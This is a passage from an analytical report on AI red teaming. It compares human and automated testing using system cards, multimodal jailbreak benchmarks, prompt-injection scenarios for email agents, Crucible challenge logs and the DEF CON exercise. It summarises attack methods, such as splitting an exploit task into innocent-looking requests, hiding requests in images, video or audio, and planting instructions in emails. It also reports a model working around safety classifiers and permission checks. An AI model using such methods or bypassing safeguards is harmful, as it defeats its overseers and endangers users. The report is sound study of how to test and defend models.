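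Testing conversations with distressed users also takes emotional judgment. Testers played users who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or expressed an intention to harm themselves. A reply to a grieving person can contain no forbidden content and still be cold or unwise, so Bullwinkel and colleagues want testers to ask whether an output makes them uncomfortable. Microsoft was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that describe each scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky behavior and grade the possible harm to the user.

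Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that only people can assess the full range of interactions that users might have with AI. But the guidelines could help to automate part of that assessment. Once experts have written the scenarios and examples of good and bad replies, one language model can simulate the user and another can apply the grading rules. Developers now automate at least the user simulation.

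### Simulated users and fixed tests in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Each conversation develops in response to the model's messages, and the score is the share of those messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI says this can expose problems that appear only late in a long conversation.

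Anthropic divides a similar job between people and software. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model with two levels of safeguards. Policy experts write a persona, objectives and tactics for each simulated user, and an older Claude model writes the user's messages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), the new model behaved appropriately from start to finish in 60% of conversations about suicide and self-harm. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own chatbot, it did so in 94%. The margins of error are wide, at 14 and 7 percentage points respectively, but too small to explain the gap. Testing only one of these deployments would have given a poor idea of how the model behaved in the other.

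Anthropic's experts then reported that, in the conversations, the model sometimes implied self-harm could be a way of coping, even in replies that discouraged it and directed the user to human support. Anthropic changed the chatbot's instructions before launch, which partly fixed the problem. It does not report whether the scoring rules had already caught those replies. If they hadn't, this is the kind of failure Microsoft's red team had in mind, although people found it in software-generated conversations.

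Automated tests can also be small. Anthropic's new test of influence operations, such as networks of fake citizens on social media, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. Ten independent conversations give a 95% chance of seeing a failure only if it occurs at least 26% of the time. Anthropic could presumably generate thousands more conversations, so the test may be small because writing scenarios and checking the results takes too much work.

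The broadest test in Anthropic's system card uses single messages covering 112 combinations of 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, the new model gave harmless replies 94.67% of the time, down from 97.09% for its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5. Most of the decline relative to Claude Opus 5, another recent model, came from questions about illegal drugs. In replies that it framed as reducing harm, the new model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. An overall rate could not reveal that pattern, so someone had to look at the replies or at least at the results by subject.

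OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests use prompts that attacking models, including one called GPT-Red, generated by trying to defeat earlier GPT models on biology, violence and cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3% of them, depending on the category. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused only 5.8% in one biology category. OpenAI acknowledges that this comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the attackers developed the prompts against earlier models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so the high scores probably aren't just memorization. But a fixed set of old attacks can't measure how well the new model would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

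OpenAI also tested requests that combined text with images, and both companies tested agents that write code or operate a computer. These fixed tests resemble benchmarks more than red teaming. They let a company quickly check a new model for known failures, which should leave its red teams more time to look for others.

### Searches for new failures

Both companies also used open-ended attacks. One of OpenAI's targets was dots, a set of always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra that can read email, browse the web and use connected tools. The table shows how much effort the main searches took.

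| Target | Attackers | Stated effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, exploit-writing tasks | Trajectory Labs, with much manual work | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but four with a second model's help |
| Fable 5.1, cyber requests | 10a Labs, people and software | Over 6,700 prompts | No output that an attacker could weaponize |
| Fable 5.1, code and questions | Gray Swan's automated attacker | 24 coding scenarios and 200 questions | No working exploits, useful information on two questions |
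| GPT-6 Astra, jailbreaks | OpenAI's automated red teaming | 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the work | New jailbreaks, which OpenAI then addressed |
| GPT-6 Astra, jailbreaks | Four private firms, people and software | No figures | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |
| Dots, malicious email | OpenAI's automated attacker | 16,600 emails in bulk and 2,638 refined attempts | No successes |
| Dots, realistic work | Human testers inside and outside OpenAI | No figures | Weaknesses in protecting sensitive information and seeking confirmation |

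The figures measure different things. If the 74 hours are the testers' combined working time, Trajectory Labs averaged one request every 41 seconds, about three times as fast as the two minutes assumed earlier. That is quick for someone who reads every reply and thinks about the next move, so software may have sent some of the requests. Anthropic does not say how many of 10a Labs' prompts came from people and how many from software. OpenAI's 200,000 GPU-hours equal about eight days of computation on 1,000 chips. They include only the computation by the model under attack, and they can't be used to estimate coverage without the number of attempts.

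The tests of dots come closest to showing that people found what software missed. In the bulk test, software sent a dot 500 emails, 166 of them attacks, in each of 100 runs. In the other test, it refined a single email after each failure. No attack succeeded in either test. If the 2,638 refined attempts had been independent, the success rate of such attacks would be below about 0.11% with 95% confidence.

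Human testers impersonated coworkers, online marketplaces and other agents in email, calendar, shopping and business tasks, and found weaknesses. OpenAI changed the rules on when a dot must ask its user for confirmation and retested some scenarios. It still had known vulnerabilities to address at launch, but judged the release appropriate because the attacks usually took a lot of preparation and were often hard to reproduce. Most worked only if the user had given the dot very broad permission or the attacker used advanced techniques across several parts of the product.

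A likely explanation is that the automated tests concentrated on email, while some of the successful human attacks depended on combining email with something else. In that case, sending more emails would not have found them. But OpenAI does not say whether people and software attacked the same version. If the automated tests came after the new confirmation rules, they may have failed because people had already found the problems. OpenAI also does not give the number of human attempts, so nobody can compare the two success rates.

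The results of the jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra seem to support the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's automated red teaming found new techniques that got the model to help develop exploits, whereas the four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI also credits intensive automated red teaming with finding universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. It used these jailbreaks to improve the safeguards for GPT-5.6.

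However, software had large advantages in this comparison. Much of OpenAI's internal red teaming drew on the model's private reasoning and the rules behind its safeguards. The outside firms had less information, though they could see which safeguard had blocked a request. They may also have tested a version that OpenAI had already repaired, and they used automation themselves. Still, the results show that automated red teaming can discover new techniques. These were new ways to get help that OpenAI already wanted to block. This fits Feffer and colleagues' observation that automated methods usually vary the attack and keep the harm fixed.

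Trajectory Labs got its results by changing the scope of the test. Its testers split a forbidden job into requests that each looked educational or defensive, and never showed Fable 5.1 the overall objective. In four sessions, they obtained a working exploit after a less capable model did the critical remaining work. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1's help, so the practical danger may be small. But a test of one model in one conversation would miss this approach, and a count that covers only harms, modalities, deployments and strategies could easily leave it out too.

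Gray Swan's automated attacker worked on different tasks from the human attackers, so its lack of exploits does not show that people did better. Nearly every comparison between rows of the table has the same problem.

Anthropic found some failures without an attack, by monitoring its own staff's use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a red team would need the roughly 30,000 attempts calculated earlier, and it would also have to recreate the conditions that cause the failure. For failures this rare, monitoring real use may be more practical than either kind of red teaming.

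### An outside test before a release

Outside evaluators can find gaps even with a fixed test. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an independent group that specializes in biological risks, assesses OpenAI's next flagship model. One test measures whether a model refuses to help people evade screening, a biosecurity safeguard. With the separate safety classifiers turned off, an early version of the model rarely refused, although earlier models had refused under similar conditions.

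OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would have been protected even without the fix. Still, SecureBio had used a ready-made test to find that one layer of defense was missing. Finding this failure depended more on choosing a relevant question than on whether a person or a program asked it.

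SecureBio gained access on October 26, 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted its final report on November 13. The public release followed on November 17, the same day as OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and less than 11 weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. A six-week operation like the one for Phi-3 would take more than half of that interval. A team that has to repeat its tests for each release, and again after each fix, has a strong reason to automate those it already knows how to run.

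### How much weight the companies' accounts can bear

These accounts describe real products, and testers often had access that outsiders lack. The accounts are much better evidence of how developers work than laboratory experiments on obsolete chatbots. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all combine people with automation, although they could save money by dropping the more expensive method if it added nothing. This modestly supports both of Microsoft's claims. But companies may also keep human testers to reassure customers and regulators, or because they haven't yet learned to automate the work, so common practice isn't conclusive evidence.

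The companies also decide what counts as a failure. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks to Anthropic, which reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one consisted of permitted work and the other ten relied on requests its policy allows. OpenAI likewise counted a jailbreak by the private firms only if it passed OpenAI's own severity tests. This is reasonable, since a trick that produces nothing dangerous deserves less attention. But "no jailbreaks found" in a system card means that none met the developer's definition, and a reader with a stricter definition might count several.

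The testers have commercial ties as well. Anthropic hired the outside testers of Fable 5.1's safeguards under contract, and OpenAI describes longstanding relationships with its private firms. Working with a company for a long time should make testers more effective, but it also gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it. A developer's embarrassing admissions are therefore more convincing than the successes it reports. Anthropic reported that its new model handled harmful single messages worse than its predecessor, and OpenAI disclosed that dots had known vulnerabilities at launch. Microsoft wanted people to adopt PyRIT, which makes its insistence that the toolkit cannot replace manual testing somewhat more credible.

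None of the accounts has a control group or compares people and software on equal terms. Bullwinkel and colleagues ask how red teams could standardize their practices to communicate their methods and findings clearly. Even without a new experiment, developers could record whether people or software found each failure first, in which version, and whether the other method could reproduce it. For dots, OpenAI could make its results far more informative by reporting which version each group attacked and how many hours the human testers worked.

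## Tests in images, audio, video and integrated products

In the illustration with 1,200 test combinations, the four modalities and two deployments multiply the work by eight. If a model that resisted an attack in a plain text chat always resisted it in other modalities and products too, a team could test 150 combinations and skip the other 1,050.

Safety results from text prompts may not hold for images. Microsoft's red team tested whether a vision language model, which takes an image and a text prompt and replies in text, would help with illegal activities. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the model usually refused typed requests but often complied with requests placed in an image. They give no rates, and one model can't show how common the weakness is. Researchers have since compared media across many more models, with mixed results.

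### Why a refusal in text may not carry over

Pictures and typed words reach a language model in different ways. *Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design for video models, in which one component turns each frame into numbers and a learned layer converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for words. A filter that scans typed text will miss harmful words in a picture. The language model must also apply refusals it learned mostly from text to this different kind of input.

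*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) tested how well safety training in one medium protects a model in others. Pan, Fu and colleagues gave extra training to MiniCPM-o 2.6, an open model that accepts text, images and sound, then sent it the same harmful requests in several forms. The table gives the share of requests that drew a harmful reply, counting only inputs the model understood.

| Extra safety training | Text | Text with words in an image | Text with speech | Text with image and speech |
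|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
| Text only | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| Text and images | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |

Training on text alone cut failures by 63% on text requests, but by only about 35% on requests that involved an image. Training with images also helped a lot with speech, even though the training data included none. The two training sets differed in content and method as well as medium, but a second set with images gave similar results.

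### Images

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) isolates the effect of modality fairly well by presenting harmful instructions from 13 scenarios entirely as images, without changing their meaning. Across three open models, the attack success rate was on average 11.6 percentage points higher than with typed text, a much smaller gap than the one in MiniCPM-o 2.6.

In a larger manual exercise, the gap often disappeared or reversed. For Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, 26 professional red teamers wrote 363 pairs of prompts, each with one version in text and one that included an image. People who did not know which model or medium they were judging rated the harmfulness of the replies. The attack success rates were:

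| Model | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 5% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 20% |
| Pixtral 12B | 61% | 63% |
| Pixtral Large | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 47% | 31% |
| Qwen Omni | 35% | 33% |

Ford and colleagues give lower rates for some of the older models elsewhere in the paper. But *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), which covers the first phase of the work, has nearly the same figures as this table.

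For GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Omni, the average result in text predicted the average result with images very well. But 211 of the 363 image prompts paired a harmless picture with harmful typed words, so the model could still read the harmful part as text. Only 89 put the words inside the picture, as Microsoft's team had done. The results are therefore better evidence about adding a picture to a request than about putting the request inside the picture.

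Similar success rates also don't mean that the same prompts succeeded. For GPT-5, rates of 27% and 26% imply about 98 successes with images and 94 in text. If success in one medium were independent of success in the other, only about 25 prompts would have succeeded in both, and a team testing only in text would have missed about 73 of the successful image attacks. The true overlap is probably much larger, since some requests are easier to get past a model in any medium. But a team needs to know the overlap before it drops the image tests, and it can't work that out from average rates.

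A result for one model may not hold for the next. GPT-4o was much harder to attack with images than with text. A team that skipped image tests for GPT-5 for that reason would have missed a rise from 9% to 27%. Different people rated the two generations, which may account for some of the change. These models are also no longer current, so their near-equal rates are weak evidence about the latest ones.

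### Speech

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, found that refusals carried over well from text to speech. They tested eight speech model versions in English and Chinese, using mostly synthesized voices. Without a jailbreak, every open model and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of explicitly harmful requests. Gemini 3 Pro refused clearly spoken requests more often (92.1%) than English text requests (82.5%).

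Protection of passwords, account numbers and similar secrets was less consistent. When a request contained such a secret and asked the model to repeat or reformat it, Gemini 3 Pro disclosed it 23.9% of the time in text and 77.7% in clear speech. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 68.5% to 89.8%. The five open versions disclosed secrets slightly less often in speech, but still more than 60% of the time. A text test would have revealed the problem in the open versions but badly understated it in Gemini 3 Pro.

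Open models look less safe when tested with recordings of real people. *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in five European languages on subjects including crime, self-harm and stereotypes. The three proprietary models gave clearly harmful replies at most 3.1% of the time, compared with 21.9% for the open model Voxtral. Most open models did worst when a person spoke the harmful content.

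Most open models also did worse when a harmful text request came with a recording of only silence or background noise, which few red teams would think to list as an attack strategy. For Voxtral, adding such a recording to the same text raised the share of harmful or borderline replies by as much as 20 percentage points.

The average rate of clearly harmful replies was 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other four languages. Microsoft found that Phi-3.5's refusals carried over from English to other languages in text, but these rates suggest that the result may not extend to speech.

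Differences between media can be small, and their direction can vary between models. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compares two older models, one of which gave more toxic replies to audio and the other to text, with small gaps in both cases. Results also vary by type of harm. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), most models tested with audio did worse than their own average on privacy and psychological harm, and better on physical and financial harm. A team that tested only violent spoken requests could therefore overestimate a model's safety.

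Some harms arise only from the sound of a request. Wang and colleagues had a synthesized child's voice ask ordinary questions, such as how to use a power drill. A model should answer an adult directly but tell a child that an adult needs to help. GPT-4o-Audio answered directly every time, and Gemini 3 Pro did so 59.5% of the time, even though the researchers had reminded both models in the instructions that the voice and background might matter. When the researchers instead wrote "The speaker is a child" into a transcript, the best text model answered directly only 7.5% of the time. The models often had the knowledge to respond appropriately and could usually identify the voice if asked, but they often failed to use that information when answering. A text test could not find this failure unless someone had already thought to describe the speaker.

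Manual testing is also harder to staff when testers have to speak their prompts. Savoldi and colleagues surveyed the researchers who had volunteered to record their prompts, and 56% said speaking harmful words made them feel more personally responsible than writing them, while another 23% said it probably did. Some had trouble finding a private place to record, and only half of the 52 volunteers agreed to make their recordings public. Developers seem to do little of this testing, or at least publish little of it. Of 38 speech models that Savoldi and colleagues reviewed, 11 came with a safety evaluation that named the languages tested, and only three of those evaluations covered any language besides English.

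### Video and combinations of media

Liu and colleagues tested 24 models on 1,132 synthesized ten-second videos, each with two written questions. One question stated the harmful request openly, and the other replaced the harmful words with a reference to something in the video, so the text looked innocent by itself. The average attack success rate was 39.1% for the open requests and 67.2% for the innocent-looking ones. Even the models that refused most often were more vulnerable to the innocent-looking requests. Attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 7.8% of the open requests and 19.9% of the others.

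Still images would have exposed much of this weakness. Across the models, attacks using video succeeded on average only 8.6 percentage points more often than those using single images. With the innocent-looking questions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B failed 66.9% of the time when given one frame and 77.2% when given 64. A team could therefore use stills for a first round of testing and keep video for harms that depend on movement or the order of events.

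In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on 5,020 video samples. Harmful requests in text alone succeeded 14% of the time on average. Adding a related harmful video raised the rate to 36%, and pairing the video with an innocent-looking question raised it to 48%. One model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, was slightly safer when a video accompanied the harmful request. The models had not simply failed to understand the videos, since their descriptions of what the videos showed were about 91% accurate.

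To see why recognition did not lead to refusal, they looked at the models' internal activity. At each layer of a model, they averaged the activity for a set of inputs associated with refusal, μ_refusal, and for a set of other inputs, μ_other. The direction from one average to the other is

w = (μ_refusal − μ_other) / ‖μ_refusal − μ_other‖

They then measured how far the activity for a new input lay along w. In all six models, a harmful video with an innocent-looking question scored lower than a harmful text request. This correlation suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models had learned to associate refusal more with harmful words than with harmful scenes.

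The failure was also easy to reduce once it was found. Adding an instruction to summarize the visual evidence before deciding cut the average attack success rate from 48% to 0.8%. Every video in that test was harmful, so it didn't measure how often the instruction would make a model refuse harmless videos.

The evidence on video is still limited. The models in the first study are old, and those in the second are small. Zhang and colleagues' samples include all of Liu and colleagues' benchmark, so the two results are not independent. Many of the clips are short and synthetic, and the models usually received 16 frames of each in one study and eight in the other, so they could easily miss a brief event. Both studies concern video as an input. In early 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues still listed what risks to look for in models that generate video as an open question.

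Combinations of media also need testing. Pan and colleagues converted 972 harmful requests into 24 forms each and tried them on 11 models. Averaged across the models, the attack success rate was 16% for a single medium, 31% for text with one other medium, and 37% for text combined with speech and either images or video. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate changed little, at 7%, 9% and 11%. The newer Gemini 3 Pro also started at 7% but rose to 20% and then 28%.

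The most dangerous form of request varied by model, so a team cannot test that form alone. Across the 11 models, eight different forms were the most dangerous for at least one model. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 6% of requests in a single medium and on 51% of requests that combined text with noisy speech.

A small pilot can help a team decide which tests to drop. The team takes 59 requests that the model refused in text and sends each one in the new medium. If the model refuses all 59, the team can be 95% confident that it would refuse more than 95% of such requests in that medium. Doing this for 15 harm categories takes 885 attempts per medium, a tenth of the number needed to try all ten attack strategies. The result applies only to the kinds of request in the pilot, and the team would have to repeat the pilot for each new version of the model.

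### Judging pictures, sound and video

The comparisons so far all concern models that take pictures or sound as input and reply mostly in text. Testing a product that generates pictures or sound is different because a person or an automated system has to look at or listen to the output to judge it.

Microsoft's red team tested an image generator for gender bias by describing people at work, such as a secretary and a boss, without stating their gender. It sent each prompt 50 times and labeled the people in the images by hand. The repetition was necessary because a single picture of a male boss with a female secretary is unremarkable, and bias shows only in the proportions across many images. With 50 images, the margin of error on a proportion near one half is about 14 percentage points, so the test can detect a strong bias but not a slight one. Twenty such prompts would require labeling 1,000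 images.

Video takes longer to check than text. If each of the 70,800 attempts in the earlier illustration produced a ten-second clip, playing every clip once would take about 197 hours, not including the time needed to judge them. The case for automated scoring is therefore stronger for video than for text.

Automated scorers agree fairly well with people about written replies to images and videos. Liu and colleagues had 40 people with AI expertise label 1,132 replies. Two general language models each agreed with the majority label about 88% of the time. Classifiers built for safety did worse, and one missed 43% of the harmful replies.

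The researchers improved on this by using the scorer's uncertainty. They asked a language model to rate each reply from 1 to 5, but instead of taking its single answer, they weighted each rating k by the probability p(k) that the model assigned to it:

score = Σ k × p(k)

If a scorer gives 2 and 4 equal probability, its final score is 3. Counting scores above 2.85 as failures raised agreement with people to 91%, though the scorer still flagged 12% of harmless replies. Pan and colleagues used a majority vote of five language models, which agreed with people in 89.6% of 500 cases on whether a reply was harmful.

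Those figures are for text and may not hold for generated pictures or voices. Pan and colleagues used two models to check generated images and videos, but only for whether each one matched its description. The models agreed with each other on 92.4% of images and 88.7% of videos. Checking whether a picture matches its description is easier than judging whether it is harmful, and the two models could both be wrong even when they agreed.

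A common workaround for audio is to transcribe it and judge the words. Savoldi and colleagues did this with the spoken prompts because scorers that process audio directly do not yet perform well enough. Transcription works when the harm is in the words. For example, a transcript is enough to show whether a speech generator read harmful text aloud or refused. *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (2025) reports that conventional generators never refused such text, whereas some newer ones refused much of it. But a transcript would not reveal a threatening tone or an imitation of a real person's voice, and it would have removed the evidence that Wang and colleagues' speaker was a child.

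Some scorers now accept text, images, video and audio. *OmniGuard* (2025) presents one, which its developers evaluated on 15 public benchmarks. Such a tool could do much of the first sorting, but benchmarks contain harms that someone has already labeled. A red team would therefore still need people to check a sample of the outputs that the scorer passed, especially for a new kind of output.

### What integration adds to the test list

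Building a model into a product changes what an attacker can reach. In Microsoft's example of an email assistant, a scammer might hide an instruction in an email to display a malicious link. Language models often struggle to tell instructions from the material they are meant to process, so the assistant may include the link in its summary. Depending on where it leads, the link might steal data or install malware.

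The product formula counts integration as a single alternative to standalone use, so it leaves out most of the extra testing. Suppose a product takes only text, and its assistant reads messages and attachments and can only write summaries. An attacker has two ways in and perhaps two aims, a misleading summary or a malicious link, which makes four pairs to test. If the developer adds calendar invitations and web pages as text sources, and lets the assistant send email, change appointments and search old messages, there are four ways in and five aims, or 20 pairs. With ten strategies per pair and 59 attempts per strategy, the work grows from 2,360 attempts to 11,800.

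Developers can shorten this list by changing the product. If the assistant can't send email, four of the 20 pairs disappear. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model given untrusted input may produce any output and may reveal any private information in that input. A team that accepts this advice will spend less time estimating how often an injection succeeds and more time finding out what a successful one could do.

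The source of an instruction can matter as much as its content. Wang and colleagues found that models refused unsafe instructions much less often when the instructions came from a tool's output than when they came from the user. Microphones can also pick up untrusted instructions. In another test, the researchers played an unsafe instruction in the background of an ordinary spoken request. Among the cases where a model responded unsafely, it handled the same instruction safely on its own in 47% to 82%, depending on the model, so testing the instruction alone would have missed those failures.

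A model's safety can depend on the setting in which it runs, so testing the model alone can overstate or understate the danger of a product. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every prompt injection in a coding environment, but some succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. The instructions in Anthropic's own chatbot made a later model handle conversations about self-harm better.

Some failures of AI products have nothing to do with the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an attack on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot in which an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted replies from the length of each piece of text sent. Microsoft's red team found another such flaw in an AI video-processing product that relied on an outdated version of an ordinary video-handling component. An attacker could upload a malicious file to reach the company's internal systems. The testers found the flaw with standard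 security methods, starting with a scan of the services the product used. Sending the model more prompts would not have exposed it. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network.

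## Data from open red teaming platforms and competitions

Developers seldom report whether a person or a program found a given failure. Crucible, a free website where anyone can practice attacking AI systems, has logs of both attempting the same tasks. Seven employees of Dreadnode, the security company that runs the site, analyzed the logs. Their paper, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025), covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

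In a typical challenge, the user has to extract a secret string, called a flag, from a language model. Some challenges connect the model to a database or let it run commands. Users can type into a chat window or send requests with a program, for which Crucible supplies sample code. The site verifies each solution automatically, so there is no dispute about what counts as a success.

### Success with and without automation

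Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they took on. Mulla and colleagues group everything one user did on one challenge into a user-challenge pair, and count the pair as automated if the user automated any of it. Users solved 69.5% of the automated pairs and 47.6% of the entirely manual ones. The table splits the automated pairs into two groups, with counts calculated from the published rates.

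| Method | User-challenge pairs | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand only | About 6,280 | About 2,990 | 47.6% |
| Mixed | 187 | 118 | 63.1% |
| Automated only | 160 | 123 | 76.9% |

The lower rate for mixed pairs doesn't show that human involvement hurts, because a user who fails with manual attempts and then writes a program has probably met a difficult challenge, whereas someone who automates from the start may already know what will work.

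Automation was also rare. Mulla and colleagues say 5.2% of users employed it, but that figure is the share of user-challenge pairs, 347 out of about 6,627. People working by hand therefore produced more than 90% of the solves. They solved 28 of the 30 challenges at least once, and only about 21 people tried the other two by hand. Users who automated solved 29. A red team needs only one tester to find a failure, and by that measure manual users did almost as well as those who automated, although they had 18 times as many pairs.

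### How the researchers identified automation

Nobody asked the users whether they had automated their attacks. Mulla and colleagues inferred it from the logs, which they divided into sessions. A session is a run of attempts by one user on one challenge with no gap longer than five minutes. They then classified the sessions in several steps:

1. They labeled a session manual if it had ten or fewer attempts. They labeled it automated if it had more than 1,000, or more than 40 within any minute.
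2. They read and labeled another 159 sessions themselves.
3. They trained a classifier on these labels. It relied mostly on the number of attempts, the variety of internet addresses and the regularity of the timing.
4. Two language models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, read the sessions that the classifier thought might be automated. If either model saw automation, the session counted as automated.

This left 868 automated sessions out of 19,823. The researchers can't have applied the rule in the last step exactly as described, because GPT-4o alone flagged 881 sessions. They also think they probably mislabeled some people with regular habits as programs.

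A bigger problem is that the number of attempts helps determine both the label and the result. Someone who gives up on a challenge after three tries counts as a manual failure, while 1,001 attempts in one session count as automated and offer far more chances to succeed. The 47.6% manual success rate therefore includes many casual visitors, whereas the 69.5% automated rate covers only persistent ones. The rule can also favor manual testing, since a program that succeeds within ten attempts is classified as manual.

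Mulla and colleagues report an average of 8.0 attempts in manual sessions and 472.5 in automated ones. The automated figure can't be an average over all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total on Crucible. If the manual average is right, about 62,700 attempts remain for the automated sessions, or 72 each. At Crucible's overall success rate of 1.97% per attempt, eight independent attempts would have a 15% chance of at least one success, and 72 would have a 76% chance. The number of attempts alone could produce a gap in success as large as the one on Crucible, even if the automated attacks were no better than the manual ones.

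Users also chose their own method. Those who can write a program to attack a model probably already know more about such attacks, although the sample code reduces that advantage. Differences in challenge difficulty seem to matter less. Based on the published success rates, manual users would have solved about 48% if they had spread their efforts across the challenges in the same proportions as users who automated, which is almost exactly what they did solve.

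The comparison is good evidence that making many attempts works, which is what Microsoft said automation was for. It is weak evidence on whether a program attacks better than an equally persistent person. Testing that requires researchers to set the tasks and control the conditions, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which includes a contest for human attackers.

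### Speed, and two contrasting solves

Mulla and colleagues say that manual solves were 5.2 times as fast as automated ones, but the medians they give are 1.5 minutes for manual solves and 11.6 minutes for automated ones, a ratio of 7.7. They also give a median of 22 minutes for all successful users, which is impossible if the three figures measure the same thing. Even a correct ratio would be hard to interpret. Users have no reason to automate a challenge they can solve manually in two minutes, so automated solves come disproportionately from challenges that users had already failed to solve quickly.

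They suggest that automation suits systematic searching, while people are better at creative leaps. Their timings don't fit this very well. People were faster by a median of 13 minutes on challenges that called for systematic exploration, and automation was faster by 12 minutes on those that connected the model to other software.

Two of their examples illustrate the idea. In one, a program sent 614 requests to a chatbot connected to a movie database, varying their form and wording until the chatbot revealed part of a table it was supposed to hide. Few people would have continued through 613 failures. In the other, a person needed only 12 attempts to get a model to reveal its flag, by making the request look harmless. That challenge was fairly easy, since 71% of the people who tried it by hand succeeded. Because the two challenges were different, the examples show two ways to succeed but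 not that either attacker would have failed at the other's task.

Most of the targets were old even then, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models. Dreadnode also has a commercial interest in automation. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists it as a seller of red teaming platforms, and examples from its automated attacks appear in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026).

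Crucible's design also favors software, because a flag is either right or wrong and takes almost no effort to check. *AIRTBench* (2025) gives language models the same description and starter code that human users receive, then counts the flags they find. A team testing for bad medical advice has no quick right-or-wrong check like this.

### The crowd at DEF CON

If the aim is volume, a company could also recruit more people. A public exercise at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tried this in August 2023 with language models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* (Groll, 2023) quotes Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic: "One thing you just can't do internally is red team at scale". CyberScoop observed at the time that no industry existed to run such tests.

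According to the organizers' Business Wire announcement, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part over two and a half days. They shared 156 laptops and had 50 minutes each to attempt as many of 21 tasks as they could. That is up to 1,870 hours of manual testing, or most of a working year for one person. In the earlier illustration, testing 1,200 combinations for common failures took 2,360 hours, so a crowd of this size could supply most of those hours.

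People took longer over each attempt than the illustration assumed. They held 17,469 conversations, averaging up to 6.4 minutes each. They also chose which tasks to attempt. The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 2,350 conversations about extracting a hidden credit card number but only 191 about overcorrection (inconsistent treatment of a minority group). Spread evenly over eight developers' models, those 191 would give each model about 24, and 24 independent attempts have a 29% chance of missing a failure that occurs 5% of the time. A single task, with 414 conversations, covered every language other than English.

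Participants submitted 6,384 conversations for grading, and graders accepted 2,702. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gives success rates of 76% for faulty math, 61% for invented geography and 45% for legal misinformation. These rates are shares of submissions, and participants submitted a conversation only when they thought they had succeeded, so the rates greatly overstate how often an attempt worked. Across all tasks, accepted submissions made up about 15% of all conversations.

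The results were also hard to use. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the summary of the organizers' later report, which says the data did not identify which developer's system produced each reply. Some developers had supplied research models with little safety training, and others had supplied products with extra layers of protection, so a developer could learn very little about its own system from a pooled failure rate.

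The exercise found that the most successful strategies, such as asking for a story or speaking with authority about a subject, were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Users could therefore lead a model into the same errors by accident. A narrower team might have missed this finding.

A year later, the organizers gave the crowd a more open task, this time testing OLMo, an open language model. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, a winner recalls that participants had to find flaws missing from the model's documentation, and that one-off jailbreaks were no longer the goal. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how a panel from OLMo's safety program judged the reports and paid cash for those that showed a need to change the documentation. A crowd can look for problems that nobody has listed, but someone who knows the system well has to read each report and decide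 whether the problem is new.

### Contests to attack AI agents

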